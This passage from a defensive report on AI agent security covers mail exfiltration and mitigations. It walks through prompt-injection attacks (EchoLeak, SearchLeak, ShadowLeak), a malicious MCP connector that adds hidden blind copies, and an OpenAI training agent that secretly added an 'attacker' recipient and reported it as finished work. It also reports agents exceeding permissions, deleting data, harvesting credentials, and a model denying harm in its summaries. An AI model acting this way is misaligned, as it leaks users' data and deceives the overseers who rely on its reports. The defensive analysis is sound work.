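The agent could not see the extra address either, because it never appeared in the model's context. To send a message, the agent calls the server's tool with a recipient, a subject and a text. The altered server adds the extra address, passes the message to Postmark with the company's valid token, and reports success to the agent. Better judgement by the model would therefore not have helped, and a person approving each draft would not have seen the extra recipient. Restricting the token to sending would not have prevented the copying, because a blind copy is a normal part of sending. A limit on permitted recipients (covered in a later section) could have blocked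 it.

Koi estimated that the package copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20 per cent were in active use, and treated each of those as one organisation:

1,500 × 0.20 = 300 organisations

300 × 10 to 50 emails a day = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

Only the number of downloads is a measurement. Koi openly describes the result as a guess, and it sells a product that blocks packages like this one, so it has an interest in a large number. Changing just the assumed share in active use moves the result a long way:

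| Share in active use | Organisations | Emails copied per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | 750 to 3,750 |
| 20% (Koi's assumption) | 300 | 3,000 to 15,000 |
| 50% | 750 | 7,500 to 37,500 |

Estimating the number of organisations from downloads is also doubtful. Automated build systems can download the same package many times, so 1,500 downloads may represent far fewer than 1,500 users, and some users may have kept an older version that lacked the extra line. But new users can join every week, in which case a single week's downloads would be too low a starting point.

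The case is stronger evidence than a laboratory test because somebody published working malicious code that people could install. But Koi does not name any organisation that had mail stolen or show a stolen message, so the harm is unknown.

The developer did not answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm. The deletion prevented new installations, but existing ones would keep copying mail until their owners removed them. Koi advised those owners to uninstall the package and change any credentials they had sent by email.

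The leak affected mail that companies sent, not mail they received. Koi's examples include invoices and password resets. If a company used the package to email reset links to its customers, the leak put those customers' accounts at risk, even though the customers had never installed an agent.

### EchoLeak

An AI assistant can leak mail even if it cannot send any. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving passages from their organisation's data, including the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Microsoft Teams chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Aim extracted such data with a single incoming email.

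The email contained instructions that read like ordinary business text addressed to the employee. It stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and the retrieval software picked it up along with genuine material. Copilot followed the instructions and put sensitive information from its context into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's application loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker's server. Aim called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything.

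Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could not send email on its own. A company that checked only whether Copilot had permission to send email would have concluded that it could not pass mail to an outsider.

The attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context at that moment. According to Ravia, that meant the whole conversation, whatever Copilot had retrieved for it, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. That was less than the whole mailbox, because the employee's question largely determined which mails and files Copilot retrieved. The attacker could, however, instruct Copilot to pick the most sensitive item among them.

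Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

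Nobody has documented harm to a customer. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed the flaw affected no customers, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers did not obtain user data. Microsoft has the server records needed to judge this but also an interest in finding no harm, and no independent evidence contradicts its account.

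Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from an AI product in commercial use. Researchers carried it out, and no attacker is known to have done the same. It was also less new than the claim suggests. Willison described it as an extended version of attacks that researchers had already carried out on a dozen products. Those attacks usually required the user to click a link, but EchoLeak removed that step because the image loaded automatically.

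Customers could apparently do little to protect themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knew, no setting available to administrators would have prevented the attack, although Windows Central blamed Copilot's default configuration in its headline. Aim sells protective software for AI applications, so it benefits if customers believe that settings are not enough. But Microsoft chose to repair its own servers, which is consistent with Aim's account.

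### Cases from 2026

A year after EchoLeak, the security company Varonis found another way to extract mail from Microsoft 365 Copilot, this time through its company-wide search. The Next Web reports that the attack, called SearchLeak, chained three bugs and could expose emails, calendar entries and indexed files. The employee had to click a link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft domain, so even a careful employee was unlikely to notice anything wrong, and a filter for suspicious addresses was unlikely to block it.

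*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), Varonis's own account, lists multi-factor login codes among the data at risk. These codes normally expire within minutes, so an attacker would have had to use them at once. Microsoft catalogued the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June, rated it critical and released a patch. The EchoLeak fix had closed one route for getting data out of Copilot, but Copilot could still read the same mail, and the researchers found another route.

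The best-documented case without an attacker comes from OpenAI. *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises OpenAI's 18 November 2026 report about an agent in a training run. The agent's task was to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, the harness replaced the session's history with an accurate summary that still described the fitness document.

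The agent nevertheless began looking for a script about vehicle costs, which nobody had mentioned. When it couldn't find one, it assumed that a colleague had rebuilt the environment, and it wrote scripts to add a blind-copy recipient to outgoing emails about costs. In its reasoning, it called this recipient "attacker". It looked up the original task and saw that it had nothing to do with email, but dismissed the mismatch as a quirk of the test environment. In its final message, it reported the extra recipient as finished work. It never delivered the fitness document.

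The scripts never ran, no email was sent, and OpenAI's automatic monitoring caught the case. The company found eight similar cases in the same training run. It suspects a link to training data meant to make models more resistant to prompt injection, and it has withdrawn one such dataset. That dataset can't be the whole explanation, because models not trained on it behaved similarly.

This was a research model in training, so the case provides little evidence of how often a released product would do the same. But it weakens the assumption that secret copying has to begin with a malicious email, because a filter on incoming mail would have had nothing to block. Cornelißen advises least privilege, meaning that an agent writing a document shouldn't have access to outgoing mail.

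### Why nobody notices

PocketOS learned of its deletion within minutes because its database was gone, but a mail leak is harder to notice because it leaves every message in place. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* observes that each component can look legitimate on its own, as when the agent receives an email, retrieves documents it is allowed to read, visits a public address and returns an answer.

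The agent signs in with its own valid token and uses permissions that its owner granted, so security software has no failed logins or stolen passwords to flag.

The traffic also passes through ordinary servers. Postmark itself delivered the copies that the malicious package created, and EchoLeak's image request went through a Microsoft service. In ShadowLeak, a demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research tool with a connected Gmail account, a hidden instruction in an email led the agent to send inbox data to the attacker's web address. The request left from the provider's servers, where the agent ran, so a company could have examined every browser and laptop it owned and found no trace of it.

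Finally, the agent still completes its assigned task. Microsoft's test assistant answered the correspondent's question before it forwarded the thread. Agents using postmark-mcp delivered the intended emails. Reddy and Gujral write that with EchoLeak, the employee would have seen at most an apparently broken image or link, and the attacker could also get Copilot to leave the malicious email out of its cited sources.

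Alarms based on volume are unlikely to help if the attacker is selective. Suppose four of the office assistant's 80 daily messages concern a subject the attacker cares about. Forwarding them adds only four outgoing emails a day. An alarm set to trigger when outgoing mail doubles would not go off, and after 30 days the attacker would have 120 relevant messages.

### Records that would show a leak

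The evidence is in different places depending on the channel:

| How the mail leaves | Where to look | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A planted memory | Memory history and sent mail | A saved instruction about recipients; repeated forwards to one outside address |
| An altered connector | The mail service's delivery log | Blind-copy recipients that the agent never named |
| A web address or image | The assistant's activity log and outgoing web requests | Outside addresses with long, unusual contents |
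| A forwarding rule | The mail server's settings and change history | A rule that nobody in the company remembers making |
| A script the agent wrote | File changes and the agent's action log | Mail settings changed during an unrelated task |

Koi advises anyone who used postmark-mcp to search their email logs for blind copies to the developer's domain, which works once the domain is public. A more general check compares what the agent asked for with what the mail service did. For a message *m*, let *C*(*m*) be the set of recipients in the agent's tool call and *D*(*m*) the set to which the mail service delivered it, blind copies included. A message needs investigating if

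*D*(*m*) \ *C*(*m*) ≠ ∅

that is, if it went to anyone the agent did not name. Under this rule, the first email sent through version 1.0.16 would have raised an alarm. The two lists have to come from the harness and the mail service, because a malicious connector could falsify its own log. Mailing lists would also need special treatment, since one address in the tool call can become hundreds in the delivery log.

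The same check would miss the forwarding in Microsoft's test, because the agent named the outside address and the two sets were therefore identical. An administrator could instead look for recipients the employee had never written to, but new recipients are common in ordinary work. If the assistant sends 40 emails a day and five go to new addresses, somebody has 150 to examine in a month. Considus's mail program uses a more selective test, which considers where the agent found an address before allowing it to send mail there. The memory history may be even quicker to search, because one saved instruction accounts for all the forwarded messages.

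EchoLeak and SearchLeak sent no email, so the sent-mail log would have contained no trace of them. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* recommends monitoring Copilot's activity, the searches it generates and its use of Microsoft Graph, the interface through which it reads a company's data. An investigator can use those records to establish what Copilot read, which is the most an attacker could have obtained. The investigator also needs records of outgoing web requests to establish what data left, and in a case like ShadowLeak only the provider has them.

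Asking the agent to report what it did helped against MemGhost, the attack in which a single email planted a false memory, but it can't reveal what the agent doesn't know. An agent using postmark-mcp didn't know about the hidden copy, so it would have truthfully reported sending one message to one recipient.

Koi's software flagged a change in behaviour between two versions of the package, and its researchers then read the code and found the malicious line without looking at anyone's mail. A company that runs the same checks before installing an update can catch an altered connector before it copies any mail, whereas a delivery log can show the extra recipient only after at least one message has been sent.

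## What incident records show, and what they cannot

PocketOS lost a real database, whereas EchoLeak is not known to have exposed any customer's data. Lists of AI incidents often include each as one entry. Several groups have collected hundreds of reports and tried to separate real harm from demonstrations. Their collections help readers check whether the famous cases are typical, but a company can't use them to work out how likely its own agent is to do damage.

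### How a report becomes a record

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Kumar, HN and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records.

An event enters the registry only if the team retrieved at least one source for it and a word-for-word quotation supports the account. The team set aside 52 leads that had no such support. Each event gets one record whether it harmed one person or thousands, so the number of records is not the number of victims. One curator decided the labels and a second person reviewed all of them, but the reviewer could see the curator's choices, so nobody knows how often two people would agree independently. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer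 sells agent-security products.

A quotation proves that somebody made a claim, but the claim may still be false. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to compare 253 incident reports with the most detailed source available, such as a company's own post-mortem. They corrected 76 reports (30 per cent), usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. Two more reports conflicted with their sources, including one in which an AI agent had supposedly deleted a Swedish television series.

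Kumar and colleagues label how each event became public and, separately, whether a real party suffered a consequence:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

The few exceptions in the last two rows are real. In one research demonstration, the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

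### Why 24 per cent is not a failure rate

The registry's main figure covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. It leaves out cases such as a person following a chatbot's bad advice. Somebody suffered harm in 81 of the 336 records (24 per cent).

It would be easy to read this as a one-in-four chance that an agent does damage. But the figure is a share of published events. Let *H* be the published events with harm, *D* the published events without harm, *F* all harmful events, published or not, and *N* all the tasks that agents have carried out. Then

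registry share = *H* / (*H* + *D*)

failure rate = *F* / *N*

Nobody knows *F* or *N*. If researchers published another 336 demonstrations and nothing else changed, the registry share would halve to 12 per cent without any agent becoming safer.

The share of existing records with realised harm depends on who publishes. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. The share rises to 31 per cent without that site and to 40 per cent without the ten largest sources. The registry's public website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, carries a fair warning that counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked".

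### Does autonomy make harm more likely?

In the same 336 records, the share with realised harm rises from 8 per cent for simple assistants to 54 per cent for fully autonomous agents. The table below, calculated from the paper's detailed counts, gives a more mundane explanation for this rise, which makes it weaker evidence for keeping a person involved than it appears. "Field events" are attacks in the wild and failures without an adversary, as opposed to disclosures and demonstrations.

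| Level of autonomy | Harm in all records | Field events as a share of records | Harm in field events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 8% | 6 of 7 |
| Needs approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 8% | 2 of 2 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 31% | 40 of 52 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 56% | 30 of 33 |

The second and third columns rise together. Most records about assistants are flaws that researchers found, such as EchoLeak, which almost never have a victim. Most records about fully autonomous agents are field events, which nearly always have one. Among field events alone, the share with harm is high at every level and doesn't rise steadily.

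Kumar and colleagues also reweighted the full catalogue so that every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure types. The shares became 42, 41, 34 and 45 per cent. Some of the groups are tiny, so these figures don't prove that autonomy is harmless either. An agent that never waits for approval may well cause more accidents per task, since nobody can stop a bad call. To find out, researchers would need the number of tasks each kind of agent had carried out.

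### How severe the reported failures are

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, looked at complaints about coding assistants. They gathered 16,586 issues from the GitHub pages of 13 models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, which left 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547. The researchers graded each from 1 to 5:

- **5, critical:** immediate and irreversible harm, such as the deletion of 3,000 lines of working code (150 cases)
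- **4, high:** severe harm that takes a lot of manual work to repair (176 cases)
- **3, medium:** silent damage, such as disabling security code so that a test passes
- **2, low:** changes that make the code harder to maintain
- **1, negligible:** matters of style

The top two grades hold 326 cases, or 60 per cent. This share does not estimate how severe a typical failure is, because the worst losses draw the most complaints, as in the study by Zhong and colleagues, and the reviewers removed bugs that had no operational impact. Both push the share of severe cases up. The grade may also depend on when a case is assessed. PocketOS's loss would have looked critical on the Saturday, but only high once Railway had restored the data.

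Data loss occurred in 170 of the cases, and 44 involved leaked secrets. In one leak, an agent hit an authorisation error, searched the developer's machine for credentials and put what it found into a web request. The PocketOS agent got its token in a similar way.

Bug fixing and system configuration account for over 65 per cent of the failures. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the risk grows with an agent's power to change things. That is plausible, but the share may be high because developers use these tools mostly for such work. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that they can't compare the risks of different tasks from their data. Their collection probably overlaps with the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, most of which also came from GitHub, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

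### Two surveys, two answers

Surveys can include incidents that companies never make public. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published two in April 2026, with conflicting estimates of how common incidents are. The results come from its announcements, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) and a second release five days later (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

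| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an incident in the past year | 47% | 65% |
| Responses from IT and security staff | 445 | 418 |
| When | September and November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Wording in the announcement | "security incident involving an AI agent" | "AI agent-related incidents" |
| Commissioned by | Zenity | Token Security |

Both sponsors sell security products for agents. Each paid for its survey and helped write the questions, while the Alliance's staff analysed the answers.

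The 18-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the difference would be about 6.5 percentage points with random samples of this size. But these were online surveys of whoever responded, and one group may have used agents more heavily than the other. Part of the gap could be a real increase, although the two twelve-month periods overlap by eight to ten months.

Wording probably contributes too. Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes the higher figure as covering "an AI agent or autonomous workflow", and "autonomous workflow" could include ordinary automation with no language model. An incident "related" to an agent also need not have been caused by it, a distinction that Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* omits.

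In the second survey, every respondent who reported an incident said it had a material impact. This is odd, because security teams deal with minor incidents all the time. Respondents may have counted only harmful incidents, in which case the 65 per cent figure leaves out many small ones, or they may have defined impact very loosely.

In the first survey, 53 per cent of organisations also said that their agents occasionally or sometimes exceed their intended permissions, and only 8 per cent said this never happens. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that should only suggest vendors but emails one for a quote. The agent could do this only because somebody had given it a way to send mail. If the survey answers are accurate, over-privileged agents are common, whatever the true number of incidents.

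### Accidental deletion and demonstrated theft

Wang and colleagues' collection gives the clearest comparison between the harm people have suffered and the attacks researchers have demonstrated. After checking, they had 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose caused the harm or achieved an attacker's goal. In 72 of these, someone was harmed in real-world use, and 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on released products. The rest came from companies' own evaluations or from threat reports describing attack campaigns.

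Of the 72 harmful incidents, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injection. Data loss was the most common result, with 32 cases, while data reached the wrong people in ten. Only ten incidents had an attacker, so at least 22 of the data losses were accidents. In one case, an OpenClaw assistant's context was shortened and it lost the user's instruction to only suggest deletions. It then deleted more than 200 emails.

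The demonstrations are almost the reverse. Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89, and 44 of those disclosed data.

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, written for Cyera, which sells data-security products, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) found a similar imbalance. They verified 344 cases relevant to businesses from 7,246 public records dated September 2023 to May 2026, and 188 of those cases had no outside attacker. They list 65 deletions and 22 exposures of data or secrets.

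Cyera's count needs more caution than the other two. Claude did the first sorting, and people then reviewed it. The published categories add up to 218, which matches neither total. Halamish and Tokarev also list three "separate" runaway bills of exactly $47,000 each, which could be one story counted three times. They say PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Crane had confirmed the recovery a month earlier.

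The collections differ in how much of the real harm they record is accidental. Among the registry's 336 records, 44 attacks in the wild caused harm, compared with 34 failures without an adversary. The collections probably differ because the registry's "in the wild" class includes misuse, where a criminal directs the agent, while Wang and colleagues excluded agents with malicious owners. Wang and colleagues' definition is more relevant to an ordinary company worried about its own agent.

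So the evidence that agents delete data by accident is good. The evidence that mail theft is rare is much weaker, because a victim has to notice an event and then publish it before anyone can count it:

published cases = actual cases × chance of noticing × chance of publishing

Wang and colleagues recorded 3.2 data losses for every disclosure. If victims were 3.2 times as likely to notice and publish a loss as a disclosure, the two would be equally common. That is plausible, because a forwarded email leaves little trace. It is also consistent with the second Cloud Security Alliance survey, whose respondents named data exposure as a consequence more often (61 per cent) than operational disruption (43 per cent), though "exposure" may include a file shared with the wrong colleague.

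Poisoning is the least documented of the three. Wang and colleagues have no separate category for it, and a planted memory would presumably count as an "untrusted instruction". The best evidence from outside a laboratory is still Microsoft's count of attempts to plant favourable memories, in which Microsoft identified no victims. A false wiki page can also look like a human mistake, so a company that finds one may never connect it to an agent.

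### What the records leave out

The most basic gap in incident records is that they don't include the number of deployments. Wang and colleagues found 13 eligible incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. If agents carried out six times as many tasks in the second period, the risk per task may not have changed.

Near misses are also scarce. The registry includes 92 failures that involved no adversary, and only five of them harmed nobody. Companies have little reason to announce that a server refused a deletion, and for 390 of the 487 records, the registry's sources don't describe how safeguards performed. Researchers therefore can't use the registry to compare how often a safeguard stopped an agent with how often it failed.

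The worst omission for studying blast radius is how much access each agent had. Kumar and colleagues' registry has a field for the tools each agent could use, but it is marked "unknown" in all 487 records. They also found too little information on how much authority agents held and whether the damage was reversible. Individual cases such as PocketOS show that a narrower token would have prevented a particular loss, but the registry can't show whether agents with less access cause smaller losses in general.

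When Wang and colleagues tried to recreate incidents, they found that reports also seldom include the system prompt, the model's version or the conversation before the harmful action. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing reporting processes are inadequate partly because they rely on public data, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning and browser history.

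According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, is drafting a scheme that would require participants to disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records. If those records included each agent's permissions, researchers could start to compare losses with the access agents had. To calculate a failure rate, they would also need companies to publish how many tasks their agents completed without trouble.

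## Scoped tokens, narrower tools and restricted destinations

Incident records leave out how much access each agent had, so the case for narrower access rests on working out what a grant permits and on laboratory tests. A grant of access can limit five things: which action the agent may take, on which object, towards which destination, how much of it, and for how long. Any limit that the grant leaves out is effectively infinite. For the invented office assistant, the excess looks like this:

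| Limit | What the assistant has | What summarising yesterday's mail needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Read, send, edit, delete, run workflows | Read |
| Object | The whole mailbox and 12,000 wiki pages | Yesterday's 80 messages |
| Destination | Any address | The employee who asked |
| Amount | No limit | 80 messages |
| Time | Until someone revokes it | A few minutes |

Limiting how many items an agent can change or delete is the most effective protection against mass deletion. It does little to protect a wiki from poisoning, because one edit to the page with the supplier's bank details is enough, so the company has to restrict which pages the agent may change. For mail forwarding, the most important restriction is on where the agent can send messages.

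### One request, from sign-in to expiry

OpenAI recommends giving an agent short-lived credentials for each task instead of a standing password or key. Applied to the office assistant, a request would go roughly like this (the ten minutes are an illustration):

1. The employee signs in through the company's usual login. The software running the agent proves its own identity separately, so the logs can tell the two apart.
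2. The employee asks for a summary of yesterday's mail. The company's authorisation system creates a task token, tied to that employee and that run of the agent, which records the purpose and scope of the work.
3. The harness exchanges the task token for a narrower one that works only at the mail service, only for reading, and only for ten minutes.
4. The harness sends its request with the narrower token. The mail service checks that the token is genuine, current, meant for this service and sufficient for reading, and then returns the messages.
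5. The token expires. If the agent tries to read more mail an hour later, the service refuses.

The wiki would have refused this token at every stage. OpenAI also advises keeping credentials out of the model's context so that the model can't be tricked into revealing them. If someone leaves this kind of token in a file, as happened with another token at PocketOS, it will probably have expired before an agent finds it.

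Expiry also limits the damage after an agent is stopped, because stopping the agent doesn't revoke its token. Suppose an administrator stops the assistant after five minutes, but a script it started is still deleting ten wiki pages a second with a token that has ten minutes left. The script has already deleted 3,000 pages and can delete another 6,000 before the token expires. Revoking the token prevents those further deletions if the wiki checks for revoked tokens on every call. If the wiki checks only the expiry time, somebody has to find the script and stop it.

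### How settled the standards are

Most of these steps use existing standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the internet's technical rules.

| Standard | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 scopes | A user lets a program do certain kinds of things without sharing a password | Published in 2012; in use across the web |
| Token exchange | A program trades one token for another, usually narrower | Published in 2020 |
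| Rich authorization requests | A request can include details such as an amount or an account | Published in 2023; each service defines its own details |
| MCP's authorization rules | MCP servers use OAuth and accept only tokens meant for them | Part of MCP since 2025; optional, and still changing |
| *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* | Advice on applying such standards to agents | Individual draft, not an IETF standard |

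OpenAI cites the third revision of that last document and labels it a work in progress. A company can therefore build the five steps today with established parts, but must decide for itself how to describe an agent's task.

Ordinary OAuth tokens are "bearer" tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Short lifetimes reduce this risk but don't remove it. A newer standard, DPoP, ties a token to a secret key held by the program that requested it, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

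### Where ordinary scopes are too coarse

An OAuth scope usually permits a kind of action, such as sending mail or deleting items, without restricting who receives the mail or how many items are deleted. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can only ask the user whether the agent may make transfers. If the user agrees, the bank never learns that the user wanted a single transfer of $100 to Bob.

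More detailed scopes only partly solve the problem. A bank could offer a scope for "transfers up to $500", but an agent asked to pay $100 could then pay $499. Adding recipients, dates and accounts multiplies the number of scopes, and some values aren't known yet when the user gives permission. For example, nobody can write a fixed scope for "a quarter of my Citi balance" before the agent has looked up the balance.

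Rich authorization requests can specify the exact amount and recipient of a payment. Sharma and colleagues object that each call then needs its own authorisation, so a user must confirm a five-call task five times, sometimes approving intermediate figures they never mentioned. The objection is fair for long tasks, though Sharma and colleagues are promoting a replacement, discussed below. For a single payment, one exact confirmation may be enough.

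### Draft-only tools, limits on arguments and quotas

A company can also narrow what a tool does. It can give the agent a tool that saves a draft for the employee to send, instead of one that sends mail. A deletion tool can accept only one wiki page at a time, and a payment tool can pay only suppliers already on file. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers deal with the risks of agents, one developer described giving agents "very specific" tools to limit what they could do. Others controlled which tools could be combined so that sensitive data didn't flow into the wrong service.

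A narrow tool doesn't limit an agent that can get the broad token behind it. The PocketOS agent sent its own web request instead of using the tools Railway had designed for agents. The program that runs the tool should therefore hold the token where the agent's shell can't read it. OpenAI advises putting each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls, so the payment system should enforce the payment limit. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends attaching the identities of the agent and the user to every tool call and checking the call against a written policy before it runs.

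Narrow tools can also gain functions without anyone deciding that they should. A connector that only reads today may be able to write after its next update. OpenAI suggests blocking new functions until their owner has reviewed them.

Quotas limit the amount. If the office assistant may delete 50 pages an hour, the first hour's loss is at most 50 pages instead of 12,000, provided the wiki counts pages and not calls:

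| What the quota counts | Pages per call | Most pages lost in the first hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | Any number | 50 |
| Calls | 1 | 50 |
| Calls | 100 | 5,000 |
| Calls | 12,000 | 12,000 |

The wiki should also count deletions over the last 60 minutes, because if the count resets on the hour, an agent can delete 50 pages at 9:59 and another 50 at 10:00. Edits need to count as well, since an agent that isn't allowed to delete a page can still erase all its text. Zhong and colleagues found more reports of overwriting than of deletion.

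A quota mostly gives people time to respond. At 50 pages an hour, the agent needs ten days to delete the whole wiki, but it can still remove 3,100 pages between six o'clock on Friday evening and eight on Monday morning, so someone has to receive an alert when it reaches the limit. Quotas work much better against deletion than against theft or poisoning, because an attacker may want only four emails a day or one changed bank account.

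Limits on individual agents or actions don't necessarily keep the total safe. Ten sub-agents with their own quotas can together delete 500 pages an hour, and many small permitted reads can reveal a whole customer list. According to Surapani and colleagues, the two main gaps in current designs are limits on such accumulation, which they call "aggregation bounds", and enforcement while the agent is running.

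### Lists of permitted destinations

An allowlist names the destinations that an agent may reach and blocks everything else. For mail, let *R* be the set of permitted recipients and *D*(*m*) everyone to whom the mail service would deliver message *m*, blind copies included. The service sends the message only if

*D*(*m*) ⊆ *R*

Restricting mail destinations would have stopped the malicious postmark-mcp package from copying mail to its developer, but only if the restriction was enforced at the mail service or at a gateway between the connector and the service. The package added the blind copy after the agent had made its tool call, so a check in the harness would have covered only the original recipients.

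Allowlists are a nuisance when an agent deals with new people. The office assistant in the earlier example sent 40 emails a day, five of them to new addresses. With an allowlist, only those five would wait for someone to approve or reject them. Adding everyone who has ever written to the company would also add the attacker, who could get on the list by sending a single email.

A network allowlist does the same for web requests, including those for images and links that can carry data out of an assistant unable to send mail. A listed destination can still be dangerous if outsiders can read what arrives there. Developers' agents need GitHub, for instance, but the attack Invariant Labs described published private data in a public GitHub repository. EchoLeak's image request went through a Microsoft service, which a company using Microsoft's software would probably have listed. ShadowLeak's request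 left from the AI provider's servers, so the company's own network rules would not have applied to it.

### Tracking where data came from

An allowlist applies regardless of what a message contains. Information-flow control, an idea from 1970s computer security, also tracks where the contents came from. Software gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether an outsider could have written it, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. When an agent mixes two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind.

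Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a confidentiality label that lists the permitted readers. If Alice and Bob may read one document, and Alice and Carol may read another, then only Alice may read a summary of both:

{Alice, Bob} ∩ {Alice, Carol} = {Alice}

Software can refuse to send that summary to Bob without understanding a word of it.

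Their system, FIDES, was built at Microsoft. One of their examples is a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails contains an attacker's instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. FIDES can handle the request as follows:

1. The main model asks for the emails. Software stores their text in a variable (a named container) and shows the model only the name.
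2. The main model asks a second, "quarantined" model to summarise the contents. The attacker's text may fool the second model, but that model has no tools and can only return text. The software stores the summary in another variable and labels it untrusted.
3. The main model calls the mail tool with the manager's address and the name of the variable that holds the summary.
4. Before anything leaves, software checks the labels against the company's policy. Nothing the attacker wrote influenced the choice of recipient, so the policy can allow the message.

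If the main model had read the emails itself, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted, and the policy would block mail to outside addresses. The defence that stopped every *Trojan Hippo* attack took this cruder approach, blocking all sending once the assistant had read the inbox. Variables allow some of the tasks that such a block prevents, but they don't ensure that the summary is true, so the attacker can still use it to mislead the manager.

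CaMeL, another design from 2025, also separates a model that plans from one that reads. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the planning model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and CaMeL checks each tool call based on where the call's data came from.

### What the tracking costs and misses

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo, the benchmark Muruaga also used. When Costa and colleagues turned off the policy checks, practical attacks succeeded again, so the protection comes from the checks rather than the rearranged models.

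With policies enforced on both agents, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent on GPT-4o and 16 per cent more on OpenAI's o1, because its variables left it free to do more. With the checks off, FIDES's extra machinery lowered the completion rate by 6.3 per cent. None of these figures measures the loss a company would notice in moving from an unprotected agent to FIDES under full policies.

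*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that few attacks succeed against CaMeL but that its usefulness is very low. The comparison is rough because the team took CaMeL's numbers from another team's paper instead of running it themselves.

The guarantee also extends only as far as the tracking, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a gap in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets an answer to "no", then has a line that changes it to "yes" if a secret email mentions a merger. If the email doesn't mention one, the program skips that line, so nothing labels the answer as secret. Anyone who sees "no" still learns something about the email. Stealing a whole mailbox one bit at a time would be slow, but even a single bit about a merger can be valuable.

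Newer designs track influence more finely or in more places. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which checks whether untrusted text influenced a call's sensitive arguments, and NeuroTaint, which follows labels through both the model and ordinary code. *PACE* (2026) ties an agent's permissions to the origin of its data. *Flowsh* (2026) brings information-flow control to the shell, which agents have often used to get around narrower tools.

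FIDES is an experimental feature of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a kit for building agents, though so far only for Python agents. Microsoft illustrates it with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a report instructing the agent to read a file of passwords and post it as a comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but doing so marks the session as private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the post. Developers can also run the labels without enforcing them, to see what they would block.

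The documentation describes some limitations. Once an outside report enters the context, the software treats everything after it as untrusted unless someone explicitly removes the report. Developers also have to label their own data, and if they don't, the software treats a tool's output as untrusted but public. Microsoft calls this secure by default, which is true for injected instructions but not for secrets, because the output of an unlabeled tool that reads private files is treated as public.

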